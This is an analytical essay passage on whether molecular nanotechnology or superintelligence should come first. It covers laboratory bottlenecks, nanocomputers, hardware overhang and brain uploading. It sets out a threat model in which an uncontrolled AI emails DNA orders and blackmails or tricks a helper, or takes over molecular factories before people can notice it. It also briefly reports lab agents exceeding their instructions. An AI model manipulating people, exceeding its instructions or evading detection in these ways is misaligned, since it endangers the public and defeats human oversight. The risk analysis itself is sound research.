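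Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed how much this helps in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*. In the median case, the software needed about a sixth as many experiments as a simpler strategy to reach the same goal. Its results were usually furthest ahead after 10–20 experiments for each quantity the laboratory could adjust, or 40–80 experiments for a laboratory with four adjustable quantities.

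Needing a sixth as many experiments doesn't always make a project six times faster, because the software may have to wait for each result before choosing the next experiment, whereas a simple search can run many at once. These laboratories also mostly look for the best settings of a process that people already understand, which is easier than inventing a new kind of machine. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026), for example, compares an AI agent with a standard statistical method at mixing colours. This is a sensible, inexpensive way to compare methods, but it reveals little about how well either would work for building an assembler.

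Fast experiments are also of little use if the system misreads the results. In 2023, the developers of a robotic laboratory called A-Lab reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded in 2024 that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought about two-thirds of its claimed successes were probably disordered versions of known compounds.

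Researchers have also automated some of the microscopes used to move atoms. In *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025), a program that had learned by trial and error moved carbon monoxide molecules across a copper surface to form a large repeating pattern. *Physics-Grounded Simulation Enables Zero-Shot Molecular and Reaction Analysis in Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (2026) describes software that helps interpret the images. It uses simulated physics, so it doesn't need earlier examples of the same molecules. *afspm* (2025) presents software for automating microscopes from different manufacturers.

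The method that Cowie and colleagues used to add carbon looks suitable for automation because it repeats the same steps. But building a machine of a billion atoms, the size Drexler allowed for a replicator, would take 500 million transfers of carbon pairs. At ten minutes each, that would take about 9,500 years with one microscope and nearly ten years with a thousand. Chemists could learn a lot from automated microscopes about which reactions work, but building an assembler would require large numbers of tools working in parallel, which nobody has yet invented.

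Laboratories also need an AI that can operate equipment as well as answer questions about it. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues gave AI agents control of an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a fine tip, and set them 100 tasks ranging from planning an experiment to analysing the data. One model that was very good at answering questions about materials did surprisingly badly at running the microscope. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions had large effects, and the agents sometimes went beyond those instructions.

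The models in that test date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what newer systems can do. The gap between knowing about laboratory work and doing it will probably last longer, because much of what an operator needs to know isn't in the instructions. *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026) addresses the problem that an agent running a tunnelling microscope may not even be able to determine what its last action did.

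### Nanotechnology in a week

Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* describes a much faster path, which he imagines an uncontrolled superintelligence taking. He points out that nothing in physics prevents a brain from working a million times faster than ours. Such a mind would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds and more than 19,000 years' thinking in a week. Human hands would seem unbearably slow to it, so it would look for the quickest way to get fast machinery of its own. He gives one possible route:

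1. The AI learns to design proteins that do particular jobs in a complicated chemical system.
2. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, which make the molecules and post them. (Some laboratories advertised a 72-hour turnaround.)
3. It pays, blackmails or tricks somebody into mixing the contents of the vials.
4. The proteins form a primitive machine that works in water and takes instructions from outside, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker.
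5. That machine builds better machines, which build better ones still, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky guessed that all this might take about a week once the AI could design the proteins. He offered this only as a route he could imagine, and expected that a mind with thousands of years to think would find a better one.

The first step is more believable now than it was in 2008, because AI systems far short of superintelligence can already design some useful proteins. But a system of proteins that work together is harder to design than a single protein. If it needs ten new proteins and each design has a 50% chance of working, the chance that all ten work is 0.1%. An AI could order ten versions of each, for a 99% chance of getting at least one working version of every protein. It would then have to find out which versions worked, and the system might still fail even if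 every part worked separately.

The second step leaves very little time for trial and error. A 72-hour turnaround allows two deliveries in a week, so the AI would have only one chance to correct its mistakes. Researchers in Ottawa needed hundreds of trials to learn how a single tool behaved. A superintelligence would choose its trials far better, but even in 19,000 years of thinking it couldn't work out a result that doesn't follow from what it already knows. The published literature might contain enough clues, since no human has read more than a small part of it, but nobody knows whether it does.

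Finding a helper is probably the easiest step, because people often do odd jobs for strangers. But an untrained helper might contaminate the samples, and the AI would need some way to see what had happened in the beaker.

The fourth step is much harder to believe. Even a bacterial ribosome, which can only make proteins, contains more than fifty proteins and several strands of RNA. The AI would have to design something more versatile and get it to work on the first or second attempt.

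In the fifth step, the AI would have to get from soft machines in water to hard ones, which Jones doubts is possible. But Yudkowsky has a good reply to the objection that experiments are slow. Molecules react in far less than a billionth of a second, and experiments take days mainly because people, couriers and large instruments are slow. An AI with its own fast molecular tools could run experiments at closer to its own speed, though only after it has the first of those tools.

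If each of the five steps had a 50% chance of working in the time allowed, the whole route would have about a 3% chance. This may underestimate the AI, because Yudkowsky expects it to try another route if one is blocked. With ten independent routes, each with the same 3% chance, the AI would have about a 27% chance that at least one works. The routes wouldn't be independent, though, because most of them would fail if simulations aren't good enough to design a working machine without many experiments.

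An uncontrolled AI would be dangerous even if it took two years to develop nanotechnology instead of a week. The extra time would matter mainly by giving people more chances to notice and stop it. A controlled AI wouldn't need to trick anybody and could use the best laboratories openly, but it would still have to wait for experimental results.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to take most of the time. The same arithmetic applies to research. Let $p$ be the share of a project's time that goes on physical work, $s$ the factor by which AI speeds up the thinking, and $\ell$ the factor by which laboratories speed up. If the two kinds of work don't overlap, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

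$$S = \frac{1}{\dfrac{p}{\ell} + \dfrac{1-p}{s}}.$$

Suppose a 20-year project requires four years of physical work and 16 years of thinking. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, the 16 years shrink to about two months. The physical work still takes four years, so the project is only 4.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking couldn't make it more than five times faster.

If the laboratories also became six times faster, the physical work would take eight months and the whole project about ten. The sixfold figure is optimistic, because it treats the reduction in experiments that Adesiji and colleagues found as a reduction in time. The table gives the overall speedup for three kinds of project.

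| Physical share of the project | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking infinitely fast | Thinking 100 times faster and laboratories 6 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.81 | 5.00 | 24.2 |
| 50% | 1.98 | 2.00 | 11.3 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 7.4 |

Nobody knows what share of the time needed to develop molecular nanotechnology would go to experiments. It is probably high for microscope work at present, and lower for designing a factory out of parts that chemists already understand. The share can also fall, since a very fast AI could do a year's worth of thinking to avoid a single day's experiment.

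Money can speed up the physical work, but only to a point. A thousand experiments of one day each would take one microscope nearly three years. A hundred microscopes could finish in ten days if the experiments didn't depend on one another. If the experiments had to happen in 50 rounds, with each round depending on the last, they would take at least 50 days however many microscopes there were. An AI that planned the experiments better might need only ten rounds, which would save time even if no single experiment ran faster.

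### Tools that build better tools

The calculation changes if each generation of tools speeds up work on the next. Suppose the first generation takes $T_1$ years and each later one takes a fraction $r$ of the time of the one before. However many generations there are, the total time never exceeds

$$T = \frac{T_1}{1-r}.$$

If the first generation of tools takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the whole series takes at most four years. If each takes 90% as long, the limit is 20 years. In both cases, the first two years depend on ordinary laboratories, and faster tools developed later can't shorten them.

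Much of the disagreement about Yudkowsky's week is therefore about the first generation. If an AI can order it by post and it works almost immediately, the rest might follow very quickly. If building it takes years of work with microscopes or proteins, superintelligence could shorten that work considerably, but not to a week.

Progress may also look slower than it is. The tools in Ottawa each work only once, so a better tool doesn't yet do much to speed up making the next. That would change once tools could work in large numbers and help to make their successors. Progress might then be much faster than the field's first few decades would suggest.

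### Whether defenders gain as much

Many of the same programs can help defenders. In *Nature* in 2025, Vázquez Torres and colleagues used AI to design proteins that block snake venom toxins, and most of the mice they treated survived a lethal dose. Proteins that recognise a particular replicator might similarly help people detect it. But the designers already knew the shapes of the toxins, and defenders may not know what a hostile replicator looks like until someone has built one.

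Physical work probably also makes up a larger share of defensive research than of replicator research, because defences need trials in soil, sea and air. In the earlier example, replicators took 20 years of research, while defences took 30 years of research and two of deployment, leaving a vulnerability window of 12 years. Suppose physical work makes up 20% of the replicator research and 50% of the defensive research. If AI makes only the thinking 100 times faster, replicators arrive after about four years and defences after about 17, so the window grows to 13 years. If laboratories on both sides also become six times faster, the window shrinks to just under four years.

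So an AI that only thinks quickly could make the gap slightly longer, even if its operators control it and divide its help fairly. Bostrom's hope that superintelligence would shorten the gap depends partly on robots, instruments and test sites. An uncontrolled AI would speed up defensive work only if that suited its own aims.

Physical bottlenecks help defenders in one way, because a government can openly use hundreds of laboratories, whereas a small group that wants to stay hidden can't easily buy a hundred microscopes. The advantage would shrink if anyone could send experiments to a commercial self-driving laboratory, and the owners would then have to check what their customers were making. Drexler thinks security systems could someday be both benign and effective, but only if people prepare them in advance.

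Companies that make DNA already screen orders for dangerous genes. In *Science* in 2025, Wittmann and colleagues reported that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that some screening software no longer recognised their genes. They did this only on computers. They then worked with the software's developers to improve it, and it caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. This is a quick and useful defence against most misuse, but the remaining 3% could be enough for a replicator that needs only one release.

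## Whether earlier nanotechnology makes AI more dangerous

Nanotechnology could also speed up AI, mainly by making computers much cheaper and more powerful. Bostrom argues for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology, partly on the premise that having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. His case is stronger than he claimed if early nanotechnology would make superintelligence more dangerous, but it could fail if early nanotechnology would make superintelligence much safer.

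In the made-up example with a 30% AI risk in either order, humanity's chance of surviving both technologies was 56% with nanotechnology first and 68.6% with superintelligence first. For the two orders to be equally safe, developing nanotechnology first would have to cut the AI risk from 30% to about 14%. The AI risk here is mainly that nobody controls the AI. Better computers would make a controlled AI more useful to its operators, whatever they wanted it for.

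### How powerful nanocomputers might be

Drexler's *Nanosystems* has calculations for computers as well as factories, and Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) lists the main results. A nanocomputer would carry out $10^{16}$ instructions per second for each watt of power, and a compact machine using 100 kilowatts could reach $10^{21}$ instructions per second. Drexler thought engineers could cool a device of one cubic centimetre that gave off this much heat, so the whole computer might be that small.

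Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, does about $2.25\times10^{15}$ 16-bit operations per second on 1,000 watts. A common but very uncertain estimate is that the human brain does $10^{15}$ operations per second on 20 watts.

| Machine | Operations per second per watt | Power needed for $10^{21}$ operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | $2.25\times10^{12}$ | 440 megawatts |
| Human brain (rough estimate) | $5\times10^{13}$ | 20 megawatts |
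| Drexler's nanocomputer | $10^{16}$ | 0.1 megawatts |

On these figures, the nanocomputer is about 4,400 times as efficient as the chip. The comparison is rough, because an instruction isn't the same as an arithmetic operation. An ordinary server processor performs only a few billion general-purpose instructions per second for each watt, so by that measure Drexler's machine would be millions of times as efficient. Newer AI chips and less precise arithmetic reduce the 4,400-fold gap by a factor of a few.

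Nobody has built such a computer, and the design is demanding. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information releases at least $2.9\times10^{-21}$ joules. Drexler's logic gates would release less than $10^{-21}$ joules each time they switched, so they would have to avoid erasing information most of the time. But even a nanocomputer a hundred times less efficient than he calculated would be about 40 times as efficient as the B200. The brain also shows that matter can compute more efficiently than present chips. In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, Snodin cites a comparison in which a brain does 10 to 100 times as much computation as a top graphics chip for the same power.

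Yudkowsky (2008) went further and thought nanotechnology could probably produce a desktop computer with more processing power than all human brains combined. By the table's estimate, eight billion brains do $8\times10^{24}$ operations per second. Drexler's nanocomputers would need 800 megawatts to match that, so a desktop version would have to waste far less energy than his designs do.

Price could matter as much as efficiency. Drexler claims that molecular factories could make products for a dollar a kilogram or less, while a leading AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. If he is roughly right, electricity and design would become the main costs of computing.

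### Sooner, with less understanding and by more people

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom concluded that faster hardware progress is probably harmful. *Superintelligence 27*, notes for a 2015 online reading group on the book, summarises his reasons. One is that AI would arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare.

A simple model gives an idea of how much sooner. Hardware and software can partly replace each other, because a fast computer can get good results from an inefficient program. Suppose somebody can build superintelligence once

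$$H \times E \ge K,$$

where $H$ is the available computing power, $E$ is the efficiency of the software and $K$ is a fixed threshold. If the product of $H$ and $E$ normally doubles every year, multiplying $H$ by 4,400 is worth about 12 years of progress. At McAleese's guess of one percentage point of risk removed by each year of alignment research, losing those 12 years would leave the AI risk 12 points higher. In the made-up example, the chance of surviving both technologies with nanotechnology first would fall from 56% to about 46%.

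In Open Philanthropy's interview summary *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015), Christiano accepts that faster AI progress may leave society less prepared for advanced AI, but he thinks other considerations offset this.

Bostrom also thought that more computing power would let people build AI with less understanding of how it works. With a fast enough computer, a programmer who doesn't know how to solve a problem efficiently can have the computer try huge numbers of programs and keep whichever scores best. The result will usually do what the tests reward, but people may not know why, or what else it will do. Yudkowsky thought the methods of his time that worked like this, such as neural networks and simulated evolution, were fundamentally unsuited to building an AI whose goals stay good for people. He joked that the IQ someone needs in order to destroy the world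 falls by a point every year and a half. This was a play on Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles about every two years.

Like McAleese, Bostrom worried that cheap computers would let small projects compete. He expected such projects to care less about safety.

### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang, the surplus of cheap computing power that worried McAleese, could also make advanced AI arrive very suddenly. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) imagine that computers keep improving while the software for human-level intelligence proves extremely difficult to write. Once somebody writes it, people or the AI itself can copy it onto all that hardware. The AIs could quickly outnumber humans and might think thousands or millions of times faster.

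If the first human-level AI needs $10^{18}$ operations per second, a data centre with 440 megawatts of B200 chips could run a thousand copies. The same electricity could run 4.4 million copies on Drexler's nanocomputers, or fewer copies at higher speed.

A sudden jump of this size would leave people little time to respond and make it harder to limit how much hardware an AI could access. A single nanocomputer using one watt, less than a phone under heavy load, would do the work of about four B200s. Sandberg (2018) worries more generally about the growing difference in speed between computers and the people who supervise them. Bostrom thought a sudden jump might also help by putting one project so far ahead that it could prevent a dangerous race. That would help only if the project controlled its AI and used the lead responsibly.

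Cheap hardware might not sit idle until human-level AI arrives, though. A reader quoted in *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, points out that weaker AI systems would already be using it. A large overhang would require a sudden, large improvement in AI's ability to use hardware, and that improvement would need an explanation.

Some people have argued for building AI quickly to avoid a hardware overhang. If the best AI systems always need a large share of the world's computers, no breakthrough can suddenly produce thousands of faster ones. This would be another reason to want AI before nanotechnology. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for their 2025 book. They object, among other things, that an AI which needs much of the world's hardware might soon discover better software and chip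 designs, so that a thousand smarter-than-human AIs could run instead. An uncontrolled AI could therefore create its own overhang, perhaps by inventing nanocomputers.

Their page also points out that companies may need far more hardware to train an AI than to run it. A standard approximation is that training a language model takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and running it takes two. If a company trains a model on $D$ tokens in a time $T$, the same computers can afterwards run

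$$N = \frac{3D}{Tv}$$

copies, each producing $v$ tokens a second. With 30 trillion tokens, 90 days of training and 10 tokens a second, that is more than a million copies. The real number might be several times lower because chips run models less efficiently than they train them, but it would still be a considerable overhang on conventional chips.

### Factories an AI could take over

An uncontrolled AI needs a way to act on the physical world. In Yudkowsky's story of an AI that develops nanotechnology in a week, the AI has to develop its tools from scratch. If people had already built molecular factories, it could send one a design. Snodin thinks an AI with its own goals could use advanced nanotechnology to make better hardware quickly, and so be able to transform the physical world.

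How much existing factories would add to the danger depends on how quickly a superintelligence could invent nanotechnology without them. If Yudkowsky's week is realistic, they would add little. They could matter much more if experiments would hold the AI back for years, because people would then have time to notice. Suppose people have a 10% chance each month of discovering and stopping the AI's project. Their chance of success is 92% over two years, but only about 2% over one week. In that case, factories that saved the AI two years of work would make it far more dangerous.

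Factories would matter most to an uncontrolled AI that wasn't superintelligent. An AI that was good at computer security but bad at inventing chemistry might still be able to misuse machines that human engineers had perfected. Limiting the range of products that factories can make, as Drexler suggested, would help against a weak AI, but against a strong one the limits would work only as well as the software that enforced them. Central control of factories, which Phoenix and Treder proposed as a defence against criminals, could help an AI that took over the control system.

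### What early nanotechnology might do for AI safety

Cheap computing would also help people who study how to control AI. Safety researchers now run large experiments on AI models, which makes it harder to accept Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that more computing power doesn't help with making AI Friendly. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligence. The team broke up the next year, and people who knew its work told *Fortune* that it never got that share. Nanocomputers would make such a promise cheaper to keep, but a company racing its rivals might still use nearly all the extra computing power to make its AI more capable.

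Another possible benefit is better monitoring. Snodin imagines governments making cheap drones the size of insects that could watch everyone and restrain people without killing them. The drones could in principle also search for secret AI projects, but nanocomputers would make those projects easier to hide. A project that needs 440 megawatts on present chips, as much electricity as a city uses, would need only about as much as 80 American homes on Drexler's machines. The drones would also give a government enormous power over its people, and Snodin fears that it might use them to make its values permanent. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom* (2015) records that Bostrom wasn't sure whether faster progress in surveillance and lie detection would reduce existential risk.

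Nanotechnology might make countries much richer, and Snodin thinks strong growth could encourage them to cooperate. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's models, richer societies are also willing to give up more consumption for safety. But countries that could make almost everything from local materials would depend less on trade. Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that there might be an arms race in molecular manufacturing, or one nation might use force to stop another from acquiring it. Governments in either situation would probably want military AI as soon as possible.

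Less destructive weapons would help AI safety indirectly. Snodin suggests that states might replace nuclear and biological weapons with ones that are more useful in war and less likely to end humanity. Waiting for superintelligence would then be less risky, so the world could wait longer. In the earlier model, if AI risk starts at 30% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, cutting the other dangers from 2% to 1% a year lengthens the best wait from about six years to about twelve and lowers the AI risk at the end of the wait from 16% to 9%.

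However, Snodin finds it just as plausible that states would build more dangerous weapons. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who notes that the United States came to avoid biological weapons it couldn't aim, while the Soviet Union worked on making smallpox deadlier and resistant to vaccines. If nanotechnology raised the yearly danger instead of lowering it, the best choice under the same model would be to build superintelligence sooner, at a higher risk.

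The effect of better tools for studying the brain is also uncertain. Nanoscale instruments might record the brain in enough detail for uploading, or help doctors make people more intelligent. Yudkowsky thought that successfully enhancing human intelligence would make Friendly AI easier. But the same knowledge could lead to neuromorphic AI, which copies some of the brain's working principles without reproducing a particular brain. In an interview with Open Philanthropy, Bostrom said that a map of the brain's connections might speed up AI and push it towards neuromorphic designs, which may increase existential risk, and that it probably wouldn't lead to uploading.

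In the made-up example, these benefits would together have to cut the AI risk by more than half to make up for nanotechnology's own dangers. That seems unlikely, since most of the benefits could also make AI more dangerous.

### Dangers that come before AI

In objecting to faster hardware, Bostrom assumes that waiting for AI is fairly safe. *Superintelligence 27* reports that Kenzi Amodei disagreed, thinking Bostrom might underrate the dangers that arise before AI.

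Her argument starts from the fact that nobody has seen any sign of a civilisation that has spread through space, although about $10^{22}$ stars are within range of our telescopes. Something must make it extremely difficult for such a civilisation to arise around a star, and writers call this obstacle the Great Filter. If the obstacle is the origin of life, humanity has already passed it, but if it lies ahead, almost every civilisation like ours fails before it spreads through space.

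An uncontrolled superintelligence that spread through space would be as visible as the people who built it, so it is unlikely to be the obstacle. If people would be fairly safe once they had a controlled superintelligence, the danger ahead probably comes before AI. One way of reasoning about our place in the universe also implies that a later obstacle is more likely than an early one. Kenzi Amodei concluded that people should worry more about other dangers, including ones nobody has thought of.

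One reader in the group objected that an AI might destroy its makers without ever spreading into space. Another thought the known dangers, even combined, didn't look nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, which suggests that we have already passed the obstacle. In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord published *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, which found that scientists know so little about how life begins that it would be no surprise if we were alone. If so, the silence is only weak evidence of a danger ahead.

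Even if Kenzi Amodei is right, her argument supports faster conventional chips, not early nanotechnology. Faster chips could bring a controlled superintelligence sooner without creating a new danger first. Nanotechnology would also speed up AI, but it would first give people the means to build dangerous replicators, which could wipe out a civilisation without leaving anything visible from another star.

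### What remains of the hardware argument

Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote before anyone knew how far AI could get on conventional chips. AI has since advanced very quickly on those chips, so superintelligence may well arrive before nanotechnology has any effect on computers. Snodin guessed only a 1–2% chance that advanced nanotechnology arrives by 2040 without transformative AI coming first. Even if nanotechnology arriving first raised the risk from AI by 12 percentage points, a 2% chance of that would add only about a quarter of a point to the overall risk.

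The fear that people would build AI without understanding it has largely come true without nanocomputers. Companies train huge neural networks and then study what they have made. Yudkowsky and Soares describe these systems as "grown rather than crafted". Nanocomputers could still make this problem worse by giving developers less reason to look for methods they understand better. Snodin very tentatively suggests that huge computing power might make AI more likely to be developed with present methods, and that this could affect its safety.

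The worry about small developers has not weakened. For now, governments can hope to track advanced AI because it needs many specialised chips. A handful of factories make the best ones, and they all depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Any limit on large training runs, such as the ban Yudkowsky called for in 2023, would rely on tracking these chips. If molecular factories could make computers anywhere from common materials, such limits would be very hard to enforce.

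A sudden jump is still possible, but it would now start from AI software that already exists. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. A 4,400-fold improvement would be like getting about five or six years of that growth at once. The jump would be most dangerous if it came when AI was already capable and people hadn't yet learned to control it. Snodin guesses that better computers would be among the first important effects of nanotechnology, before new weapons, so governments might have to deal with the jump before they had worked out how to regulate molecular factories.

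### Speeding up or slowing down nanotechnology

Snodin doesn't know whether advanced nanotechnology would be good or bad for the world overall, or whether learning that it was coming sooner would be good news. He still thinks people shouldn't try to speed it up, because the effects could be very good or very bad and people can learn more about them by waiting. Speeding it up might also be hard to reverse, because visible progress attracts more researchers and money. He warns that even publicity could speed up the field, and that stressing military uses might steer it towards dangerous ones.

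In his 2015 interview, Bostrom came to the firmer conclusion that faster progress in nanotechnology would probably increase existential risk. He was more troubled by arms races and grey goo than by the effect of better computers on AI.

Open Philanthropy was very unsure whether faster progress in nanotechnology would be desirable, and wanted to weigh the risks and benefits before funding any. Of the specialists it interviewed, Drexler blamed slow progress on a lack of agreement about what is feasible and how to get there, while Jones blamed the difficulty of the science. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would make the field grow significantly, so a single rich donor could probably speed it up. But donors who hold back for safety reasons can't stop companies such as CBN Nano Technologies from working on it.

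## Uploading and other routes to greater intelligence

In 2002 Bostrom allowed one main exception to his view that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology. Anyone who thought it important to reach superintelligence by uploading a human brain instead of building an AI would have a reason to want nanotechnology first, because it would make uploading much easier.

One argument for uploading is that a copy of a decent person should start out with decent values, which nobody yet knows how to give an AI reliably. Controlling an upload would also differ from controlling an AI, because the people in charge would have to choose the right person, copy the brain accurately and be able to stop the copy if something went wrong.

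The exception holds only if uploads are so much safer than AI that the added safety makes up for the danger from replicators. Somebody must also be able to make an upload before anyone builds a superintelligence another way.

### Scanning, interpreting and simulating a brain

Uploading takes three steps. Researchers first scan the brain to find out how its neurons connect. They then work out from the scan how each neuron responds to its inputs and how its connections change with experience. Finally, they run the result as a simulation and connect it to a robot or a virtual body.

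A brain emulation has to produce its behaviour through the same mechanisms as the original brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

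A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Showing synapses clearly requires a resolution of about 15 nanometres. Researchers usually preserve a dead brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), an online essay, calculates that one of the best electron microscopes would take about 190,000 years to photograph a human brain. Another method swells the tissue with a gel until cheaper optical microscopes can show the synapses. If this method were combined with faster optics, which no one has yet done, 16,000 microscopes could scan a brain in about a year for roughly $4 billion.

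Interpreting a brain scan may be harder than making one. Neuroscientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds over milliseconds, but they know much less about how synapses change over hours and days. An emulation whose synapses couldn't change might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't learn or form new memories. It would therefore be no use for designing shields, which would take months or years of work.

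Nanotechnology could help with all three steps. Tiny sensors could record changes in living synapses, molecular factories could make scanning equipment in huge quantities, and nanocomputers could run the emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that running an emulation at human speed would take up to about $10^{18}$ operations per second, if the program skips idle synapses. The emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mostly to hold the data in memory. On Drexler's figures, a nanocomputer could do the same calculations on about 100 watts.

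### Sensors inside a living brain

In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) compares three ways to make an AI at least as intelligent as people: programming one from scratch, building neuromorphic AI (modelled loosely on the brain), and uploading a person.

AI built from scratch, neuromorphic AI and uploading all need powerful computers, which nanotechnology could help to supply. AI built from scratch also needs research on software such as machine learning. Neuromorphic AI and uploading depend on neuroscience, but uploading needs an enormous amount of detail about the brain rather than the general principles that neuromorphic AI needs. Better computers and software would in turn speed up both neuroscience and nanotechnology.

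Eth thinks uploading is unlikely without nanoscale neural probes, sensors small enough to record activity inside and between the cells of a living brain. Neurons do much of their processing in parts smaller than a cell. They communicate through about ten common chemical messengers and some 200 less common substances, and affect their neighbours through electric fields. A dead brain under a microscope shows none of this activity. MRI scanners can examine a living brain, but their images are far too coarse, and electrodes that record single cells reach too few of them.

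Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2008 that people could upload brains without nanotechnology. Researchers would scan dead brains with many automated microscopes, study living neurons in dishes, and go back and forth between the two to improve their models. Eth doubts that this would capture enough detail, partly because cells often behave differently in a dish than in a brain.

Later work supports Eth's view that structure alone isn't enough. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded at least 90% of an animal's neurons at once in enough detail to catch every signal, and they expect this to remain extremely difficult in mammals. They suggest that researchers could instead learn how structure predicts activity in worms, fish and flies, where they can hope to measure both, and apply this to maps of larger brains. If that works, uploading won't need Eth's probes.

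It is also unclear whether probes could read out a whole living brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a description of all the synapses would take about two petabytes, and doubts that any channel could carry that much data out of living tissue without damaging it. But spread over a year, two petabytes is about 540 million bits a second, which a single optical fibre could carry. The objection is strong against scanners outside the skull, but weaker against probes that process their measurements on the spot. Placing a sensor near every synapse and removing its waste heat might be harder than sending out the data.

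Such probes might not require assemblers. Eth uses "nanotechnology" broadly enough to include new materials for computer chips, and engineers may be able to make useful probes with ordinary methods. In that case, people could speed up uploading without opening the vulnerability window, and someone who wants uploads first would have no reason to want molecular factories early.

### Eth's reasons for wanting uploads first

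Eth agrees with Bostrom that neuromorphic AI would be the most dangerous of the three. It would be as hard to understand as a brain, but it might lack the compassion that a complete copy of a kind person would have. So making an AI more like a brain makes it more dangerous at first, and safer only when the copy is nearly complete.

He prefers uploads to AI built from scratch for several reasons. Psychologists could test an upload for antisocial tendencies. Brains tolerate small errors, so a slightly inaccurate copy might still be safe. Even a malicious upload might not be a catastrophe, since billions of human minds already exist and none has taken over the world. A brain would also be hard to improve quickly, which would give people time to intervene.

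Eth expects somebody to build a more powerful AI from scratch eventually, even if uploads come first. He hopes uploads of intelligent and ethical people would build it. Robin Hanson estimated in *The Age of Em* that uploads might typically think about 1,000 times faster than we do. At that speed, uploads could put a thousand years of thought into AI safety in one year. They could also give an AI far more examples of human judgement to learn from.

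That speed is very optimistic for present chips. Thousands of chips would have to exchange results after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* finds that this would limit an emulation to about five times human speed. In a compact nanocomputer, the signals would travel much shorter distances. So uploads fast enough for Eth's plan might have to wait for advanced nanotechnology, even if researchers could scan a brain without it.

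Uploads might also differ from the people Eth has in mind. In the economy Hanson describes, companies copy whichever workers are most profitable. Hanson expects those workers to be clever, patient and law-abiding, which would help, but fiercer competition might lead companies to neglect safety. Bostrom similarly worried in 2002 that, because uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, competition might over time favour those that spend only on work. Humanity's successors could then gradually lose most of what we value.

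Brain research could lead to neuromorphic AI as well as uploading, and which arrives first could depend on how much probes speed up each one. Suppose neuromorphic AI would arrive in 2060 and uploading in 2063, while AI built from scratch is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2030 and 2090. Neuromorphic AI then has a 50% chance of coming first. If probes bring uploading forward by ten years and neuromorphic AI by five, uploading arrives in 2053, two years before neuromorphic AI, and has about a 62% chance of coming first. If probes bring uploading forward by only seven years, neuromorphic AI still arrives a year before it, and its chance of coming first rises from 50% to about 58%.

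Eth thinks probes would probably help uploading enough, since uploading needs them more. This help matters only if AI built from scratch is slow to arrive. If that AI arrives before 2050, it comes before uploading in all of these cases.

### Neuromorphic AI and the second transition

Bostrom was less hopeful about uploading in his 2014 book, and *Superintelligence 27* summarises his doubts. An attempt at uploading may produce neuromorphic AI instead. Uploads inherit human values, but people are often not very nice, and a copy good enough to do a job may not keep the original's values. Psychologists know how ordinary people behave, but not how a modified upload would. It is also not clear that progress would be slower with uploads, because as soon as one works, its owners can make many copies.

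Bostrom also worried about what he called a second transition. If uploads come first, humanity faces any dangers they bring and later the dangers of AI as well. Uploads might make the later transition safer. They would be closer to the AI in speed and intelligence than we are, so they might control it better. The group that made the first uploads might also be far enough ahead to develop AI without racing anyone. Bostrom concluded that uploading probably reduces the danger of the first transition, but he couldn't tell whether it reduces the total danger.

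We can test the 2002 exception with the earlier made-up example, in which the AI risk is 30%. Suppose early nanotechnology leads to uploads, their arrival carries a 5% risk, and their help halves the AI risk to 15%. If nanotechnology has a 20% chance of ending humanity before uploads arrive, the chance of surviving all three risks is $0.8 \times 0.95 \times 0.85$, or about 65%.

| Nanotechnology risk without AI | Survival if superintelligence comes first | Survival if nanotechnology comes first and leads to uploads |
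|---|---|---|
| 20% | 68.6% | 64.6% |
| 5% | 69.7% | 76.7% |
| 1% | 69.9% | 79.9% |

On these numbers, developing nanotechnology first is better only if its own risk is below about 15%. The exception is therefore strongest for people who think replicators aren't very dangerous, who also have the least reason to hurry AI because of replicators.

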